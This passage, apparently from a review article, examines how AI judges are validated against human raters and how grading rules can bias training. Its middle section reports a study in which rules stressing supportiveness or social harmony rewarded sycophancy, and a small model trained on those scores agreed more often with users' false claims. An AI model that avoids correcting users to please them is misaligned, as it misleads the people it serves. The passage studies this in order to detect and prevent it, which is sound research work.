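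Both tests measure how well a judge matches the human raters, so if the raters are biased, a judge can pass by sharing their bias. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for questions with fixed labels, the best possible judge under their test always predicts the majority vote. The majority vote is a sensible target when raters make independent mistakes, but a poor one when most of them accept the same confident falsehoods.

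Suppose 20 of 100 answers are confident falsehoods, and three raters accept all 20 but judge the other 80 correctly. An AI judge that makes no mistakes agrees with the raters on only those 80. Measured by agreement with the other two raters, the judge does at least as well as a left-out rater on 80% of answers, and the rater does at least as well as the judge on 100%. To pass, the judge's 80% must be higher than the rater's 100% minus an allowance. Even the 0.2 allowance used for experts only lowers that threshold to 80%, so the perfect judge fails, while a judge that copies the raters' mistakes passes.

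Omar and colleagues say that every test relying on human labels is limited by biases that people and AI share. Even when they simulated such a bias, judges less accurate than the people passed less than 5% of the time. This is reassuring about bad judges, but in the example the test fails differently, by rejecting a judge for being better than the raters.

Reference labels can show whether agreement with people is a reasonable guide to an AI judge's accuracy. One image dataset in the study had them, and people were right on 94% of its items. Eight of the nine combinations of AI judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the study's test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But this was an easy case because the people made few mistakes. To see whether an AI judge catches confident or agreeable falsehoods, researchers should test it on planted errors, as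 they would a person.

Calderon and colleagues also describe a version that compares the AI judge and non-experts against a single expert. If the expert is right, this could reward a judge for catching errors that the crowd missed. They warn that anyone can make an AI judge look good by comparing it with weak raters, so researchers should report who the raters were and how well they agreed.

### Grading rules that reward agreement

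The instructions given to an AI judge can introduce a bias even when no human rater is involved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed this with 20 values that sound harmless, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They had Claude Opus write grading rules for each value, without mentioning sycophancy, and some of the rules still rewarded it. The rules for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

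For each value, the researchers trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for 1,000 steps each, one with rules that stressed the value and the other with rules that stressed its opposite. Each copy wrote several answers to each prompt, an AI judge scored them, and training favoured the answers that scored above the average for that prompt. The researchers then tested both copies on 3,328 prompts in which a user made a doubtful or false claim.

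The copies trained with the supportive rules agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for the others, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. A model trained with a neutral judge did so 37.89% of the time, so about two-thirds of the difference came from stressing the values and the rest from suppressing them. The difference was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. It grew during training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500.

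The researchers chose these values because they expected them to produce the effect. For 20 values picked at random, some differences were positive and others negative. The experiment therefore shows that supportive-sounding rules can cause sycophancy, but it doesn't show that they usually do, and it covers only one small model. Developers can guard against the problem by stating in the rules that answers should correct false beliefs, and by checking whether the judge scores a kind correction higher than a kind falsehood before they train on its scores.

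The best choice of rater and check depends on what the answer has to get right:

| Kind of question | Who should rate | How to check the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Code and calculations | Automatic tests, with programmers for readability | Add tests that neither the model nor the raters have seen |
| Facts that anyone can look up | Crowd raters with time and sources | Plant confident errors from each model |
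| Specialist facts, such as medical advice | Professional raters in that field | Compare with the verdicts of specialists who work without a time limit |
| Questions from users with a false belief | Informed raters who did not write the prompt | Show the same false answer with and without the user's belief |
| Advice on a personal dispute | Outsiders who read replies to both sides | Look for replies that tell both sides they are right |
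| Style and ease of use | The people who will use the system | Match the answers for length where length is not the point |
| Sets too large for people to rate | An AI judge | Measure its error rates separately for each model |
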